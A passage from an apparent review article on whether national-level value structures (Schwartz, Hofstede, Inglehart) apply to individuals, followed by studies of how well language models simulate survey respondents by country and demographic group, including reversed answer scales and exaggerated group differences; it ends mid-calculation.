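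According to Smith (2002), in *Levels of Analysis in Cross-Cultural Psychology*, Schwartz first analysed individuals within separate countries to find which values related to one another consistently enough to have the same meaning in each. He used only these values in the national scores. For a later version, described in *Causes of Culture* (Schwartz, 2009), he took the average ratings of 46 values in 195 samples from 70 countries and worked out which averages rose and fell together.

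Some values are grouped differently in the individual and national analyses. The clearest case is authority and humility. *The perception of family, city and country values is often biased* (2018) shows that, in the individual circle, authority belongs to power, together with wealth, while being humble belongs to tradition. Smith reports Schwartz's finding that ratings of authority and humility correlate negatively among individuals. Across nations they correlate positively, and Schwartz calculates a nation's hierarchy score by averaging its ratings of authority, humility, social power and wealth.

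Smith attributes this to interlocking roles that some cultures build around authority and humility. A society with strict ranks needs people who give orders and people who defer, and it may teach everyone to respect both. The typical citizen of such a country may therefore rate both values higher than people elsewhere do. But within that country, people who value authority more than their compatriots do will tend to value humility less. A model that learned only the national pattern would wrongly predict that they value humility more.

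Schwartz also groups wisdom and equality together for individuals but not for nations. In his circle of individual values, both belong to universalism, the concern for the welfare of all people and of nature. In his national scores, equality counts towards egalitarianism, while wisdom counts towards embeddedness, alongside obedience and respect for tradition.

### Comparing the two structures

Examples like these show that reversals happen, but not how common they are. In *Are individual-level and country-level value structures different?* (2010), Fischer, Vauclair and two colleagues, one of them Schwartz, compared the whole structure of values at both levels, using Schwartz's survey in 53 and 66 countries.

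The first step was multidimensional scaling, which turns a table of correlations into a map. With 56 values there are 1,540 pairs, too many to compare by eye. A computer program places each value as a point on the map and moves the points until strongly correlated values are close together and weakly or negatively correlated ones are far apart. The method can produce one map from individuals' ratings and another from country averages.

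The two maps may look different even if they have the same structure, because the correlations don't determine a map's orientation or size. The second step, Procrustes analysis, removes these accidental differences by shifting, turning, flipping and resizing the maps until they overlap as closely as possible. The generalised version that Fischer and colleagues used fits several maps to a common average. If a value still lies in different places after the fitting, its relation to the other values differs between levels.

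Fischer and colleagues found substantial similarity between the two levels, though their indices were somewhat lower than they would expect if the structures were the same. Part of the gap came from particular values, such as authority and humility, that occupy different positions at the two levels. Another part came from the number of countries, because correlations from a few dozen data points are unstable. With 53 countries, two unrelated values will have a correlation between about −0.27 and +0.27 in 95% of samples. Some apparent differences between the levels are therefore probably noise in the national map.

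The result suggests that Hofstede's experience with the IBM data was not a general law. Even so, a good match between maps is weaker evidence for the ecological inference than it may seem. A common form of multidimensional scaling uses only the order of the correlations, from highest to lowest. Take three invented values:

| Pair | Correlation within nations | Correlation between nations |
|---|---|---|
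| Value 1 and value 2 | +0.3 | +0.8 |
| Value 1 and value 3 | +0.1 | −0.2 |
| Value 2 and value 3 | −0.1 | −0.7 |

The correlations are in the same order in both columns, so this form of scaling would produce identical maps. But the correlations between nations are much stronger, and the second has the opposite sign. Someone who used the national figures to simulate citizens would make their values correlate far too strongly and would give one correlation the wrong sign.

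Psychologists still disagree about whether nations need a separate theory of values. Dülmer calls the distinction between individual and cultural values a matter of debate and points to Fischer and Poortinga (2012), *Are cultural values the same as the values of individuals?*, which compares personal, social and cultural value structures. Schwartz's position is compatible with the 2010 result he helped produce, because two structures can be similar overall and still differ in the parts that matter for a particular question.

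### How much do nations differ?

Nations seem to differ little on most values. McSweeney cites a recalculation of Hofstede's data in which nationality explained roughly 2 to 4% of the differences between individuals, and a review of research on individualism that put the figure at 1.2%. At 1.2%, even a perfect correlation between nations could add only about 0.01 to a pooled correlation, which would then be almost the same as the average correlation within nations. This helps anyone who trains a model on individual records from many countries, but not a developer who has only national averages.

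Fischer and Schwartz (2011), in *Whence differences in value priorities?*, examined this question using three surveys. These covered 41,968 students and teachers in 67 countries, 42,359 people in representative samples from 19 European countries, and 84,887 people in representative samples from 62 countries. They found more agreement than disagreement between countries about which values matter most. People nearly everywhere gave high ratings to values connected with autonomy, close relationships and competence.

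A value can be part of a shared national culture only if compatriots agree about it and nations differ on it. Fischer and Schwartz found that only conformity values looked like good candidates. They concluded that their results refute strong claims that culture determines people's values.

Business people vary just as much. Ralston, Russell and colleagues (2022), in *Are societal-level values still relevant measures in the twenty-first century businessworld?*, sorted 9,147 of them from 39 societies into ten groups by their work values. In 38 of the societies, no group contained more than 32% of that society's respondents, and the largest share was 19% for Germans and 15% for Americans. If nations had distinctive values, we would expect most people from one country to fall in the same group.

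The exception was Austria, where 85% of respondents fell into a single group. But that group had only 88 members, all Austrian, so it seems more likely to reflect a peculiarity of the sample than a uniquely uniform country. The sorting method also creates groups whether or not people form natural types, so the exact percentages mean little, though the wide spread within countries is harder to dismiss.

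Schwartz can accept these findings even though his national scores are averages of individual ratings, because he does not define culture as a set of values that individuals share. Witte, Stanciu and Boehnke (2020), in *A New Empirical Approach to Intercultural Comparisons of Value Preferences*, quote his 2014 definition of culture as a "latent, hypothetical construct" that researchers can only infer from its manifestations. On this view, culture lies outside individuals, in the expectations they meet at school, at work and in law. People respond to these expectations differently, so they can disagree a great deal, and their average rating is still a clue to the pressure on all of them.

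This is a coherent defence of comparing nations. It also makes Schwartz's national scores a poor basis for simulating a citizen, and he advises against using them to describe individuals. Witte and colleagues think the definition undermines the averages as well. They argue that an average assumes a fictitious middle person, whom a divided society may not contain.

Their description of ideal value types shows how this can happen. A conformity type ranks conformity first of the ten values, tradition second, and stimulation and hedonism last. A stimulation type has nearly the reverse order. In a country divided equally between the two, the average ranks of all ten values would lie between 5 and 6.25, so the averages would show almost no priorities even though every citizen had strong ones.

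Witte and colleagues propose counting how many people belong to each type instead. They applied this method to two rounds of the European Social Survey and found two national dimensions rather than Schwartz's three. So the structure between nations depends on how researchers summarise individuals' answers, as well as on what they ask.

Smith and Bond (2019) argue in *Cultures and Persons* that describing national differences can still help to predict how individuals vary. *What Kinds of Value Motives* cites research in which a country's average value ratings predicted the moral attitudes of individuals. Such effects make the ecological inference riskier, because Firebaugh's rule requires that the national average have no influence of its own.

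### The dispute over the World Values Survey

Ronald Inglehart used national averages from the World Values Survey to argue that certain public attitudes, including trust in other people, help democracy survive. The political scientist Mitchell Seligson disputed this in a 2002 article, *The Renaissance of Political Culture or the Renaissance of the Ecological Fallacy?*, which is the best-known accusation of the ecological fallacy in this field. Countries with more trusting citizens were more democratic, but Seligson did not find that more trusting individuals were more likely to support democracy. He concluded that the national correlation was misleading.

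Inglehart and Christian Welzel replied in *Political Culture and Democracy* (2003) that Seligson had tested a different claim from Inglehart's. Democracy is a property of countries and does not vary between people in the same country, so mass attitudes can affect democratic institutions only at the national level. Inglehart would have committed the fallacy only if he had inferred something about individuals, which his claim did not require.

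Their logical point appears to be right. A trusting population might make it easier for a government to hand over power after losing an election, even if trusting people don't support democracy more than others in their country do. But Seligson's evidence still matters if the proposed explanation depends on an effect within individuals, for instance if trust is supposed to make people want democracy. The defence also covers only claims about nations, so it gives no reason to expect a simulated citizen who trusts other people to support democracy more strongly.

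The same distinction applies to the two axes of the Inglehart-Welzel map. *Mapping global values* (2006) ties them to two phases of modernisation. Industrialisation shifts societies from traditional to secular-rational values, and the move to a post-industrial economy shifts them from survival to self-expression values. This is a theory about how societies change, so it could be true even if, within each country, secular people were no more attached to self-expression than anyone else, or the beliefs that make up one axis were only loosely connected.

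National positions on the map are stable. Schwartz cites an analysis of 38 countries in which scores taken about nine years apart correlated at 0.91 on the first axis and 0.94 on the second. But a country can keep its position for decades even if its citizens' beliefs aren't organised along those axes. Greco and colleagues could recover two scores from individual answers, but if their analysis pooled people from many countries, it doesn't settle whether the same axes apply within each country. Researchers would need to repeat the analysis separately in each country and compare the results.

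### Misuse in management research

Management researchers have often used national dimensions without checking whether they hold among individuals. Brewer and Venaik (2014), in *The Ecological Fallacy in National Culture Research*, criticise the way much of their field uses Hofstede's dimensions and those of GLOBE, a later international study of culture and leadership. Both projects collected answers from individuals and averaged them by country. Brewer and Venaik point out that questions that correlate at the national level do not correlate in the same way among individuals or organisations.

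This matters most when a researcher gives Hofstede's questions to the employees of one company and adds up each person's answers. The total is given a name such as individualism, but the answers may be only weakly correlated among those employees. McSweeney reports a distinction between a "structure error", using a concept at a level where it does not apply, and a "level error", giving an individual the score of a group. The first is close to the ecological fallacy in the strict sense, and the second is the fallacy of division.

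McSweeney, discussing an earlier article by Brewer and Venaik, argues that the founders, Hofstede and GLOBE, share the blame when readers apply national dimensions to individuals. Both warned against doing this, and Hofstede co-wrote that his dimensions are meaningless as descriptions of individuals. But both also describe their dimensions and findings in ways that invite the mistake.

McSweeney also repeats a case that Breidenbach and Nyíri reported in 2009. They wrote that the chairman of DaimlerChrysler decided against appointing a Japanese manager to run a plant in India because he believed that Shinto and Hindu culture did not go together, even though most of the plant's workers were Muslim.

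### Where the inference is nearly safe

The main oppositions in Schwartz's circle have the best support. Rudnev's *Relations between values vary with economic development* summarises his study with Vladimir Magun and Schwartz of about half a million people in roughly a hundred countries. They reduced the ten basic values to four broad ones and calculated the correlations within each country. Openness to change correlated negatively with conservation (security, conformity and tradition), and self-transcendence (concern for others) correlated negatively with self-enhancement (concern for one's own power and success).

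Nations show much the same oppositions as individuals, with autonomy set against embeddedness and egalitarianism against hierarchy. If one country values tradition more and novelty less than another, it is reasonable to guess that people within each country who value tradition more also tend to value novelty less. This supports a guess only about the direction of the relationship, and its strength has to be estimated from individual records.

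Values that are neighbours on the circle may relate differently within nations than between them. Within countries, Rudnev and his co-authors found that openness to change tends to go with self-enhancement and correlates negatively with self-transcendence. People who want more freedom and excitement than their compatriots thus tend to put somewhat less weight on concern for others. Across nations, the closest equivalents of openness and self-transcendence are autonomy and egalitarianism, which go together, since they are neighbours among Schwartz's national orientations. The national and individual scales contain different items, so this is not an exact test, but it suggests that the reversal of authority and humility is not an isolated case.

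Some of the negative correlations may come from arithmetic. Schwartz recommends subtracting each person's average rating from each of their scores, so that the scores show relative priorities. When four scores with similar spread must add up to zero, their correlations average −1/3, whatever people believe. This could push a weak positive correlation below zero, though it would not explain why openness correlates positively with one neighbouring value and not the other. The links between neighbouring values are also weaker in richer countries, so even a correct figure for the average country could mislead about a particular one.

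Relationships between values and behaviour are just as mixed. Smith cites a study of the United States, Israel and China in which people with collectivist values were less likely to slack off in a group, and the effect was strongest in the more collectivist cultures. By contrast, people in individualistic countries report more job satisfaction, but within Hong Kong the more satisfied workers had collectivist values. Smith suggests that pay and working conditions vary greatly between rich and poor countries but much less within one country, where getting on with colleagues may matter more.

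Hofstede himself says it is unsafe to infer from his national dimensions how individuals' values are organised. The national evidence doesn't show whether Inglehart's axes hold among individuals within a country, so anyone simulating citizens has to check individual records from the country concerned. Schwartz's scores allow a little more inference. A developer who knows only the national averages can reasonably guess that a citizen unusually attached to tradition will care less than others about excitement, but has no good basis for guessing how that citizen feels about authority, wisdom or equality.

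## Does a country's name help a model predict individual respondents?

National averages support a few reasonable guesses about a country's citizens, but the guesses are the same for every citizen. Likewise, telling a model that a respondent is German can improve its prediction over one made without knowing the country, but it cannot help the model distinguish one German from another.

How much a country's name can help depends on how much of the variation in answers lies between countries. Suppose a forecaster knows the exact average answer in every country and predicts that each person will give their own country's average. Across all individuals, the correlation between predicted and real answers is η, the square root of the between-country share of variance. That share was 4.2% in Hofstede's IBM data, so η would be 0.20. With a share of 10%, it would be 0.32. But within any one country,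 the forecaster predicts the same answer for everyone. A model can therefore be accurate about national averages and useless for predicting individuals, so researchers have to test the two separately.

### Predicting national averages

Wang ran both tests on the same people and questions. The data came from Round 11 of the European Social Survey and covered 30 countries and 42 questions on subjects such as trust, immigration, religion and happiness. Wang drew 685 respondents from each country, the number available in the smallest national sample. Two small open models, Qwen 2.5-7B and Llama 3.1-8B, then answered every question in each respondent's place. (The numbers are billions of parameters, the internal weights that training adjusts.)

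For each question, Wang averaged the simulated answers by country and correlated the 30 simulated averages with the real ones. Qwen did better than Llama, and most of the detailed experiments used Qwen. They varied what the persona contained:

| Basis of the prediction | Median correlation with real national averages |
|---|---|
| Age, birth year and gender | −0.03 |
| Country only | 0.52 |
| Country, age, birth year and gender | 0.52 |
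| All 20 facts in the full persona | 0.44 |
| Full persona without country or region | 0.34 |
| No model: average of neighbouring countries | 0.55 |
| No model: region and GDP per capita | 0.62 |

Giving the model only the country's name worked as well as giving it any persona. Adding education, income, political position and other persona details did not consistently improve the results, and some of these details made the ranking of countries worse.

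An average of a country's neighbours was about as good as the model for ranking countries, given that two identical runs of the model typically differed by 0.06 on a question. The neighbours' average was much better for estimating the actual level of an answer. It missed a country's average by about 6% of the length of the answer scale, compared with 18% for Qwen with the full persona, and it was closer on 41 of the 42 questions. On a scale from 0 to 10, those errors are roughly half a point and nearly two points. Qwen also made countries too similar, with simulated averages spread only about 28% as widely as the real ones.

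A single correlation across all 42 questions could hide all this. When the questions are pooled, simulated and real national averages correlate at 0.82, but much of that correlation arises because questions with a scale from 0 to 10 have higher averages than questions with a scale from 1 to 4, in both the simulated and the real data.

### Misread answer scales

On 11 of the 42 questions, Qwen ranked the countries backwards. The worst case was the question of whether gay men and lesbians should be free to live as they wish, with a correlation of −0.82. This looks like a serious error about European values, as if the model represented the most tolerant countries as the least tolerant.

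The more likely cause is the answer scale. On that question, 1 means "agree strongly" and 5 means "disagree strongly", but Qwen's prompt gave only "Scale: 1-5". A model that associates a country with tolerance and treats 5 as the most agreement will answer 5, which the survey counts as strong disagreement. Of the 11 questions with a backwards ranking, 10 had a scale on which higher numbers meant less of what the question asked about.

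Wang tested the explanation on 22 questions, varying whether the prompt named the country and whether it said what the two ends of the scale meant. When the scale had only numbers, the country's name improved the ranking on ordinary questions and worsened it on reversed ones. When the prompt also said what the endpoints meant, the name improved the ranking on every ordinary question and on 8 of the 10 reversed questions in the main comparison. The median correlation across the 22 questions was 0.65 with the endpoints named, compared with about 0.32 in a run with numbers alone. Llama showed the same effect.

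So the model had roughly the right associations with the countries but reversed the answer scale. If a model reverses the scale for one question but not another, the correlation between the two answers changes sign, which can look just like an ecological reversal between countries and individuals. The survey's designers avoid the problem with human respondents by reading out the full question and showing a card with labelled answers.

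### Attaching the wrong country

To test whether the country's name affects the simulated averages, Wang gave every respondent a wrong country and left the rest of the persona unchanged. On the 29 questions with an ordinary scale, the median correlation between the simulated averages and those of the respondents' real countries was 0.56 with the true name, 0.40 with no name and 0.34 with a false one. A false name lowered the correlation more than omitting the name did, so the model was evidently using the name.

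But when Wang compared the simulated answers with national averages, they matched the falsely named countries hardly better than the real ones. The other facts in the persona still pointed to the respondent's own country. Even with no country named, a simple text classifier could identify the right one for 29% of the personas, compared with 3% by guessing, mainly from the wording of education, marital status and occupation. The country's name therefore has a strong influence on the answers, but it does not override everything else in a full persona.

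### Predicting individuals

To test predictions of individuals, Wang correlated the simulated answers with the corresponding real people's answers, separately for each country and question. The median correlation was at most 0.028 for either model, whether the prompt told the model to be the person or to predict the person's answers. A correlation of that size accounts for less than 0.1% of the variation in answers among people from the same country.

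Real people's backgrounds predict their answers better than that, though not well. A regression on age, gender, years of education, income and left-right position reached a median correlation of 0.210 within countries, so it explained about 4% of the variation. The comparison favours the regression, because Wang fitted it to the real answers, which the models were not given. But the models also did badly on some questions that are easy to predict. People's feelings about their household income are among the most predictable answers in the survey, with a correlation of 0.47 for the regression. Qwen's was −0.15, even though the persona stated the household's income. That question has a reversed scale, so Qwen may again have predicted the right relationship but reversed the scale. Naming the endpoints raised the median for the 22 questions from 0.010 to 0.079, which is still far below the regression.

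Simulated citizens of the same country differed mostly by chance. When Wang reran the simulation, 95% of the variation within countries came from random differences between runs. The model answered each question separately, so if only 5% of the variation in each answer reflects the persona, the correlation between two answers within a simulated country can't be much stronger than 0.05, whether positive or negative. Qwen's simulated Germans therefore had almost none of the correlations between values found among real Germans or across nations.

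The model was no better at predicting individuals in countries whose averages it matched more closely. Across the 30 countries, accuracy on averages and accuracy on individuals correlated at −0.21, with a 90% interval from −0.49 to 0.10. Switzerland had one of the best matches on averages but a correlation of only 0.014 for individuals, while Israel had a worse match on averages and the highest correlation for individuals, 0.077. Of the 435 possible pairs of countries, 232 were ranked in opposite orders on the two measures, about as many as chance would produce. This is unsurprising because accuracy on individuals is close to zero everywhere, which leaves little real difference between countries to explain. Accurate national averages are therefore no reason to trust the model's simulated individuals.

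### Is the country's name an assumption or just the best cue?

Wang concludes that the name works as a "country-level assumption", a single expectation that the model attaches to the country and does not revise when given more details about the person. This fits well with the large gain from the name, the lack of any consistent gain from those details, and the random variation among people from the same country.

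Wang also considers the more charitable possibility that country is the most informative fact in the persona, which would make relying on it sensible. Wightman, Bied and De Bie (2026), in *People Are Not Just Their Countries*, offer some support from the same round of the survey. They measured how closely each of 50,116 respondents agreed with the default answers of ten commercial models. A person's country alone explained about as much of the variation in agreement as 15 social and demographic variables together. Agreement with a model is not the same as a person's values, but the result suggests that country carries a lot of information.

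Wang replies that a model that weighed its cues properly would not become less accurate when given additional valid cues, as Qwen did when the persona included income. This objection is weaker than it seems, because the survey records income as a position within the respondent's own country. Income may therefore help predict how a Pole differs from other Poles but not how Poland differs from Sweden, and adding it could make the model's estimates of national averages less accurate even if the model used it sensibly. The stronger evidence is that accuracy about individuals stayed near zero in every version of the persona. Wightman and colleagues found that country and background explained the most in combination, and a sensible forecaster would use both.

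Another way to separate the readings is to give a model the name of a country chosen at random. Lyu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Signal or Spurious Cue?*, did this with five much larger models, including GPT-5.4 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro. Each model was given ten answers from one anonymous respondent in China, France, Britain, Italy, Jordan or the United States, and gave probabilities for that person's answers to other questions. Some prompts also named the respondent's true country. Others named a randomly drawn country, either with no explanation or with a sentence saying that the draw had nothing to do with the respondent.

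Naming the true country improved predictions of individuals slightly, lowering the average Brier score by 0.040. The score runs from 0 for a perfect forecast to 2 for complete confidence in the wrong answer, and a 50% forecast on a yes-or-no question scores 0.5. The test used seven questions that Lyu and colleagues had chosen because country was known to help with them. Without the question about unwanted neighbours, which improved most, the gain was 0.022.

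Naming a random country also shifted the forecasts, on average by about a fifth of the difference between the named country and the average of all six. The shift was just as large when the prompt said that the country was random, though a forecaster who took this into account would not have shifted at all. The random names reduced accuracy only slightly on average, and in the main test the reduction was too small to distinguish from zero.

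The results suggest that both readings are partly right. Using a respondent's true country is reasonable, and larger models gain something from it. But larger models also follow the name when it has no predictive value, and Wang's small models gained almost nothing from any other information. The results don't show whether the association with the name comes from survey results, online discussion or stereotypes, since all three could produce the same ranking of countries.

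### Personas within a single country

If every respondent comes from the same country, the country's name cannot help, so any accuracy a persona adds must come from personal details. In *Assessing the Reliability of Persona-Conditioned LLMs as Synthetic Survey Respondents*, Taday Morocho, Cima and colleagues (2026) tested this on the American part of the World Values Survey, using 31 questions and two small models, Llama-2-13B and Qwen3-4B. Each model answered once with a persona and once without. Each persona contained up to eight facts, including age, education, occupation, income, religion and ethnicity.

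| | Exact match without a persona | Exact match with a persona |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-13B | 37.0% | 36.6% |
| Qwen3-4B | 39.1% | 39.8% |

Random guessing would match 27.3% of the answers. Neither difference between the columns was statistically significant. Without a persona, the models had no information about the respondent and could only give more or less the same answer for everyone. Giving them eight facts about the person left their accuracy about the same.

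Personas made predictions worse for some groups, which the averages don't show. Taday Morocho and colleagues also scored how close each answer came to the real one when it wasn't an exact match. By that measure, personas made Llama worse in five of six age groups, with the largest drop among people in their fifties. Results for small groups varied widely. Llama's exact matches for people who had never had a job fell from 39.2% to 30.6%, while Qwen's for 15 Orthodox Christians rose from 32.8% to 37.1%. With so few people and only one run per question, some of these changes are probably chance. But a researcher who uses simulated respondents to study minorities would be relying on the models' accuracy for small groups like these.

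Random guessing is also an easy baseline to beat. *When Synthetic Users Fail* (2026), discussed in the next section, compares four models with a harder baseline, a lookup table of answers by demographic group.

### Do larger models do better?

Larger models respond to personal details. In *Large Language Models Substantially Compress Well-Being Dispersion*, Powdthavee (2026) asked six current models, including Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.6 Luna, to predict the life satisfaction of 93,901 people in 66 countries and territories. For each step up a ten-step income ladder, satisfaction on a ten-point scale rose by 0.22 points in the real data and by 0.24 to 0.28 points in the models' predictions. When Powdthavee changed only the income stated in the persona, Claude's predictions rose by 0.15 points per step.

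These personas were much more detailed than Wang's, though, and included answers about money troubles, trust, religion and how much control people felt they had over their lives. The income results are also averages over large groups, so they don't measure how well the models predicted any particular person. An earlier study that Powdthavee co-wrote, *Simulating human well-being with large language models* (Pataranutaporn, Powdthavee and colleagues, 2025), did measure individual errors. Ordinary regressions missed a person's life satisfaction by 1.37 points on average, while four models, including GPT-4o mini and Llama 3.3 70B, missed it by 1.57 to 1.80. The regressions again had the advantage of learning from real answers.

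In that study, models given a detailed persona and asked about personal well-being relied too little on the country's name, which complicates the idea that they rely on it too heavily. After adjusting for personal characteristics, actual life satisfaction differed from the American level by −2.1 to +1.0 points, depending on the country. In the models' predictions, the differences usually ranged from −0.5 to +0.5, even though every persona named the country. Mexicans, Colombians and Peruvians are much more satisfied than their circumstances suggest, but the models' predictions showed almost none of this.

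A current model given a sparse persona can still be wrong about the people within a country. Li, Rettinger and Beyer (2026), in *Do LLMs Reproduce the Age Gap in Loneliness?*, gave three models only a country and an age group and asked them three questions about loneliness. In France, Italy, Poland and Sweden, adults under 35 are lonelier than those aged 65 or over, by 0.9 to 1.3 points on a scale from 3 to 9. DeepSeek V4 Flash got the direction right in all four countries. Older people were clearly lonelier in Mistral Small 4's answers for three of the countries, and in GPT-5.6 Terra's answers for Italy and Poland.

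GPT-5.6 Terra did much better when Li and colleagues asked it to estimate the distribution of scores in each age group instead of answering as a member of the group. For Italy, it estimated that younger adults were lonelier by 0.85 points, close to the real difference of 0.89. When it answered as individual respondents, its answers made older adults lonelier by 0.65 points. This error fits the common stereotype that older people are lonely, but the experiment cannot show that the stereotype caused it.

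Accurate averages from a large model also don't show that it can predict individuals. Lam, Voo and Ma (2026), in *The conditional superiority of fast silicon sampling*, simulated 2,012 Singaporeans with GPT-5.4 and got moderately accurate averages, but the answers varied too little. Doudkin (2026), in *Marginal Fidelity Does Not Establish User Simulation in Demographic Synthetic Survey Panels*, points out that a model can match published averages by estimating them directly, without simulating anyone. For three demographic groups whose results had not been published, neither simulated respondents nor direct estimates were more accurate than the national figures. Three groups are too few for a firm conclusion, but unpublished results are a good test because the model cannot have seen them in training.

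Wang's two models date from 2024 and are tiny by current standards. They show that a model can rank countries moderately well while predicting almost nothing about the individuals in them, and that a numerical scale without labels can reverse a ranking. They can't show how large the gap is in a current model. Lyu and colleagues come closest to repeating the test on larger models, but they used six countries and seven selected questions, and their prompts included ten of each person's own answers, which carry far more information than a demographic persona, as a later section explains. The contrast between 0.028 and 0.210 therefore describes two small models that were mostly given unlabelled scales, and a larger model given the full wording of the questions might well narrow it.

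## Do models exaggerate or flatten the differences between groups?

Wang's small models made people too alike, both within each country and between countries. Studies of larger models seem to find the opposite, that a simulated person's politics, education or country determines their answers far more than it does among real people. Both findings can be true, because a model may understate how much the members of a group differ from one another and overstate how much the groups differ.

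ChatGPT both flattened and exaggerated the differences between groups when political scientists had it play respondents to American election surveys in 2023. The simulated answers varied less than the real ones, but simulated Democrats liked liberals more and conservatives less than real Democrats did.

### How uniformity raises the group's share

The between-group share of variance, η², can rise because the groups' averages move apart, or because the members of each group become more alike.

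Suppose real answers to a question have a variance of 100, of which 10 lies between countries and 90 within them, so η² is 0.10. A model gets every country's average right but halves the standard deviation within each country. The variance within countries falls to a quarter of its real value, 22.5, and η² rises to 10/32.5, or 0.31, which makes country seem about three times as important as it is.

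Actual losses of spread can be larger. When Lam and colleagues simulated Singaporeans, the spread of answers, measured by standard deviation, was on average only about 24% of that among real Singaporeans. If spread shrank this much within every country and the country averages stayed correct, η² would rise from 0.10 to 0.66. The loss varied by subject, and the simulated answers kept up to 70% of the real variation on homosexuality, which divides Singaporeans.

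In general, let b be the spread of the simulated country averages divided by the real spread, and let w be the same ratio for people within a country. Then

η²(model) = b² · η² / (b² · η² + w² · (1 − η²))

where η² on the right is the human share. The model's share is higher than the human one whenever b is larger than w, even if both are below 1. A model can therefore make countries too similar and still make country seem too important.

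*This human study did not involve human subjects* (Hullman, Broska and colleagues, 2026) describes a test on 156 published experiments in which models reproduced up to 81% of the main effects. But the models also produced statistically significant results for up to 83% of the effects that had not been significant in people. Too little spread among the simulated participants may also help explain this second result, because when they hardly differ from one another, even a tiny difference between two groups can pass a significance test.

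### Four models and a lookup table

*When Synthetic Users Fail* (Chen, Zhu and Zheng, 2026) provides the most detailed evidence that models exaggerate the differences between groups. The study tested Claude Haiku 4.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Llama-3.1-8B and Llama-3.3-70B on 10 questions from the General Social Survey, asked between 2016 and 2024, and 16 from the latest World Values Survey, asked in 63 countries. Each model received a respondent's demographic profile, which included political views for Americans and the country for everyone else, and either picked one answer or gave a probability for each option.

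Chen and colleagues compared the models with predictors that don't use a language model. The main one was a lookup table built from half of the real respondents and tested on the other half. For the World Values Survey, it returned the most common answer among people of the same country, education and age group, or among everyone from the same country if fewer than 20 people matched.

| Exact answers predicted | General Social Survey | World Values Survey |
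|---|---|---|
| Lookup table | 58.9% | 38.8% |
| Best model result | 58.9% | 27.7% |
| Worst model result | 49.6% | 17.0% |

On American attitudes, the best model only tied with the table, and a regression on the same demographic facts beat both, at 62.2%. On world values, every model was 11 to 22 percentage points less accurate than the table.

The table has the advantage of containing real answers to the same questions. Exact matching is also a strict test, since 11 of the 16 world questions use a scale from 1 to 10. When Chen and colleagues instead measured the distance between predicted and real answers, Sonnet was off by 1.84 scale points on average and the table by 1.74. Much of the table's lead in exact matches therefore probably comes from containing the exact numbers people favour, rather than from being much closer to their answers overall. No model beat the table on distance either.

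The models reproduced the overall distribution of answers much better, especially when they gave probabilities. For the American questions, the distance between their distribution and the actual one was between 0.01 and 0.02, on a standard measure where 0 means the two are identical and 1 means they do not overlap.

To measure exaggeration, Chen and colleagues subtracted the human share of variance from the model's:

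stereotyping index = η²(model) − η²(human)

A positive index means that group membership accounts for more of the variation in simulated answers than in real ones. When Sonnet gave single answers, its median index was +0.08 on the American survey and +0.11 on the world survey. The larger Llama's was +0.14 on the world survey. Each model had an index clearly above zero for 31 of the 32 combinations of a world survey question and a grouping. Larger models did not do better, and Sonnet's index was higher than the smaller Haiku's.

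Confidence in banks is the most extreme case. Among real Americans, political views explained about 1.5% of the variation, and the share with a great deal of confidence ranged only from 13% to 24% across seven political categories. In the simulated answers, political views explained up to about 67% of the variation. Political views matter more for real attitudes to gender roles, where they explained about 10% of the variation, but in the models' answers they explained 60 to 69%.

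Chen and colleagues then worked out which group a company or campaign would target if it used the simulated answers. For each question, they chose the group with the largest share of people at the high end of the scale. With Sonnet's single answers, this was the wrong group in 50% of the American cases and 72% of the world cases. The typical gap between the highest and lowest groups was 2.3 times the real gap on the American survey and 2.5 times on the world survey.

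Some of the large divisions in the simulated answers barely exist among real people. Chen and colleagues counted cases where real groups differed by at most 10 percentage points but simulated ones differed by at least 25. On the world survey, this happened in 28% of cases for Sonnet and up to 41% for Haiku and the larger Llama. Real people with different levels of education differed by less than five points on whether government or individuals should be responsible for providing for people, while the simulated groups differed by 74 points.

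Models sometimes get the direction of group differences right. The preregistered 2026 study *Can LLM-Simulated Respondents Pre-Test Survey Questions?* compared simulated answers with a survey that people answered later. The simulated respondents agreed with one another more than people did, but their answers correctly predicted which questions groups would answer differently, and in which direction, for three of the four kinds of group tested.

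### What the index can mistake for exaggeration

Not all of these figures show that the groups' averages moved apart. The gaps compare the share of each group at or above a cutoff, so uniform answers can turn a small difference in averages into a large gap. If a model answers 5 for every less educated person and 6 for every more educated one, and the high end starts at 6, the shares at the high end are 0% and 100%. Among real people whose averages also differ by one point but whose answers have a standard deviation of 2.5, the gap would be about 16 percentage points. The 74-point gap could therefore come from a modest difference in averages combined with very little variation within each group.

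Small samples are another problem. Even if a grouping has nothing to do with the answers, the averages of small groups differ by luck, and the expected η² is

(number of groups − 1) / (number of people − 1)

Chen and colleagues calculated the human share from the full surveys but simulated only about 100 people per question. With seven political categories, chance alone would give an η² of about 0.06, which is close to Sonnet's median American index of 0.08. Chance could have a much larger effect on the country figures, because the world sample had only about 91 people per question. If they were spread over all 63 countries, η² would average 0.69 even if the country's name had no effect. Their margins of error come from repeatedly resampling the same people, which does not remove this bias. The 67% for confidence in banks is far too large to be chance, but the smaller median figures are much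 less certain.

The wording of the task can also raise η². Under the single-answer prompt, the task was to "predict how this specific person would answer" from the profile alone. A sensible forecaster who knows only people's politics would make the same prediction for everyone with the same politics. Politics would then explain all the variation in the forecasts, however little it explains in the real answers. The lookup table would also score highly on the stereotyping index, since it gives one answer per demographic group. A high η² in predictions therefore doesn't by itself show that a model overestimates the effect of politics.

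*Answering the persona, not the person* (2026) avoids much of this difficulty. It gave Gemini and GPT-5-mini personas with 31 facts about real people, and measured in absolute terms how much variance the persona accounted for. In the table, the total variance of the human answers is 1.

| | Explained by the persona | Unexplained | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 0.19 | 0.81 | 1.00 |
| Gemini | 0.62 | 0.26 | 0.87 |
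| GPT-5-mini | 0.47 | 0.15 | 0.62 |

Both distortions appear here. GPT-5-mini's unexplained variance was less than a fifth of the human amount. That reduction alone would have raised the share of variance explained by the persona from 19% to about 57%. But the amount of variance explained by the persona was also more than twice the human amount for GPT-5-mini, and more than three times for Gemini.

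A forecaster who gave each persona's true average answer would produce an explained variance of about 0.19. Choosing the most likely option instead of the average could add some variance, but the excess in both models is large. The study also tested how well the personas predicted answers not used to fit the relationship, which guards against the small-sample bias. The persona explained 19% of the variation in people's answers, 70% in Gemini's and 73% in GPT-5-mini's. This is better evidence of real exaggeration than the stereotyping index, though it concerns whole personas rather than countries.

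### Why Wang's models seem to do the opposite

In Wang's main runs with Qwen, the simulated country averages had about 0.28 of the real spread, and the simulated people within a country had about 0.6. Since b is smaller than w, country should matter less in the simulation than in reality. For a question with a human η² of 0.10:

Between countries: 0.28² × 0.10 = 0.008

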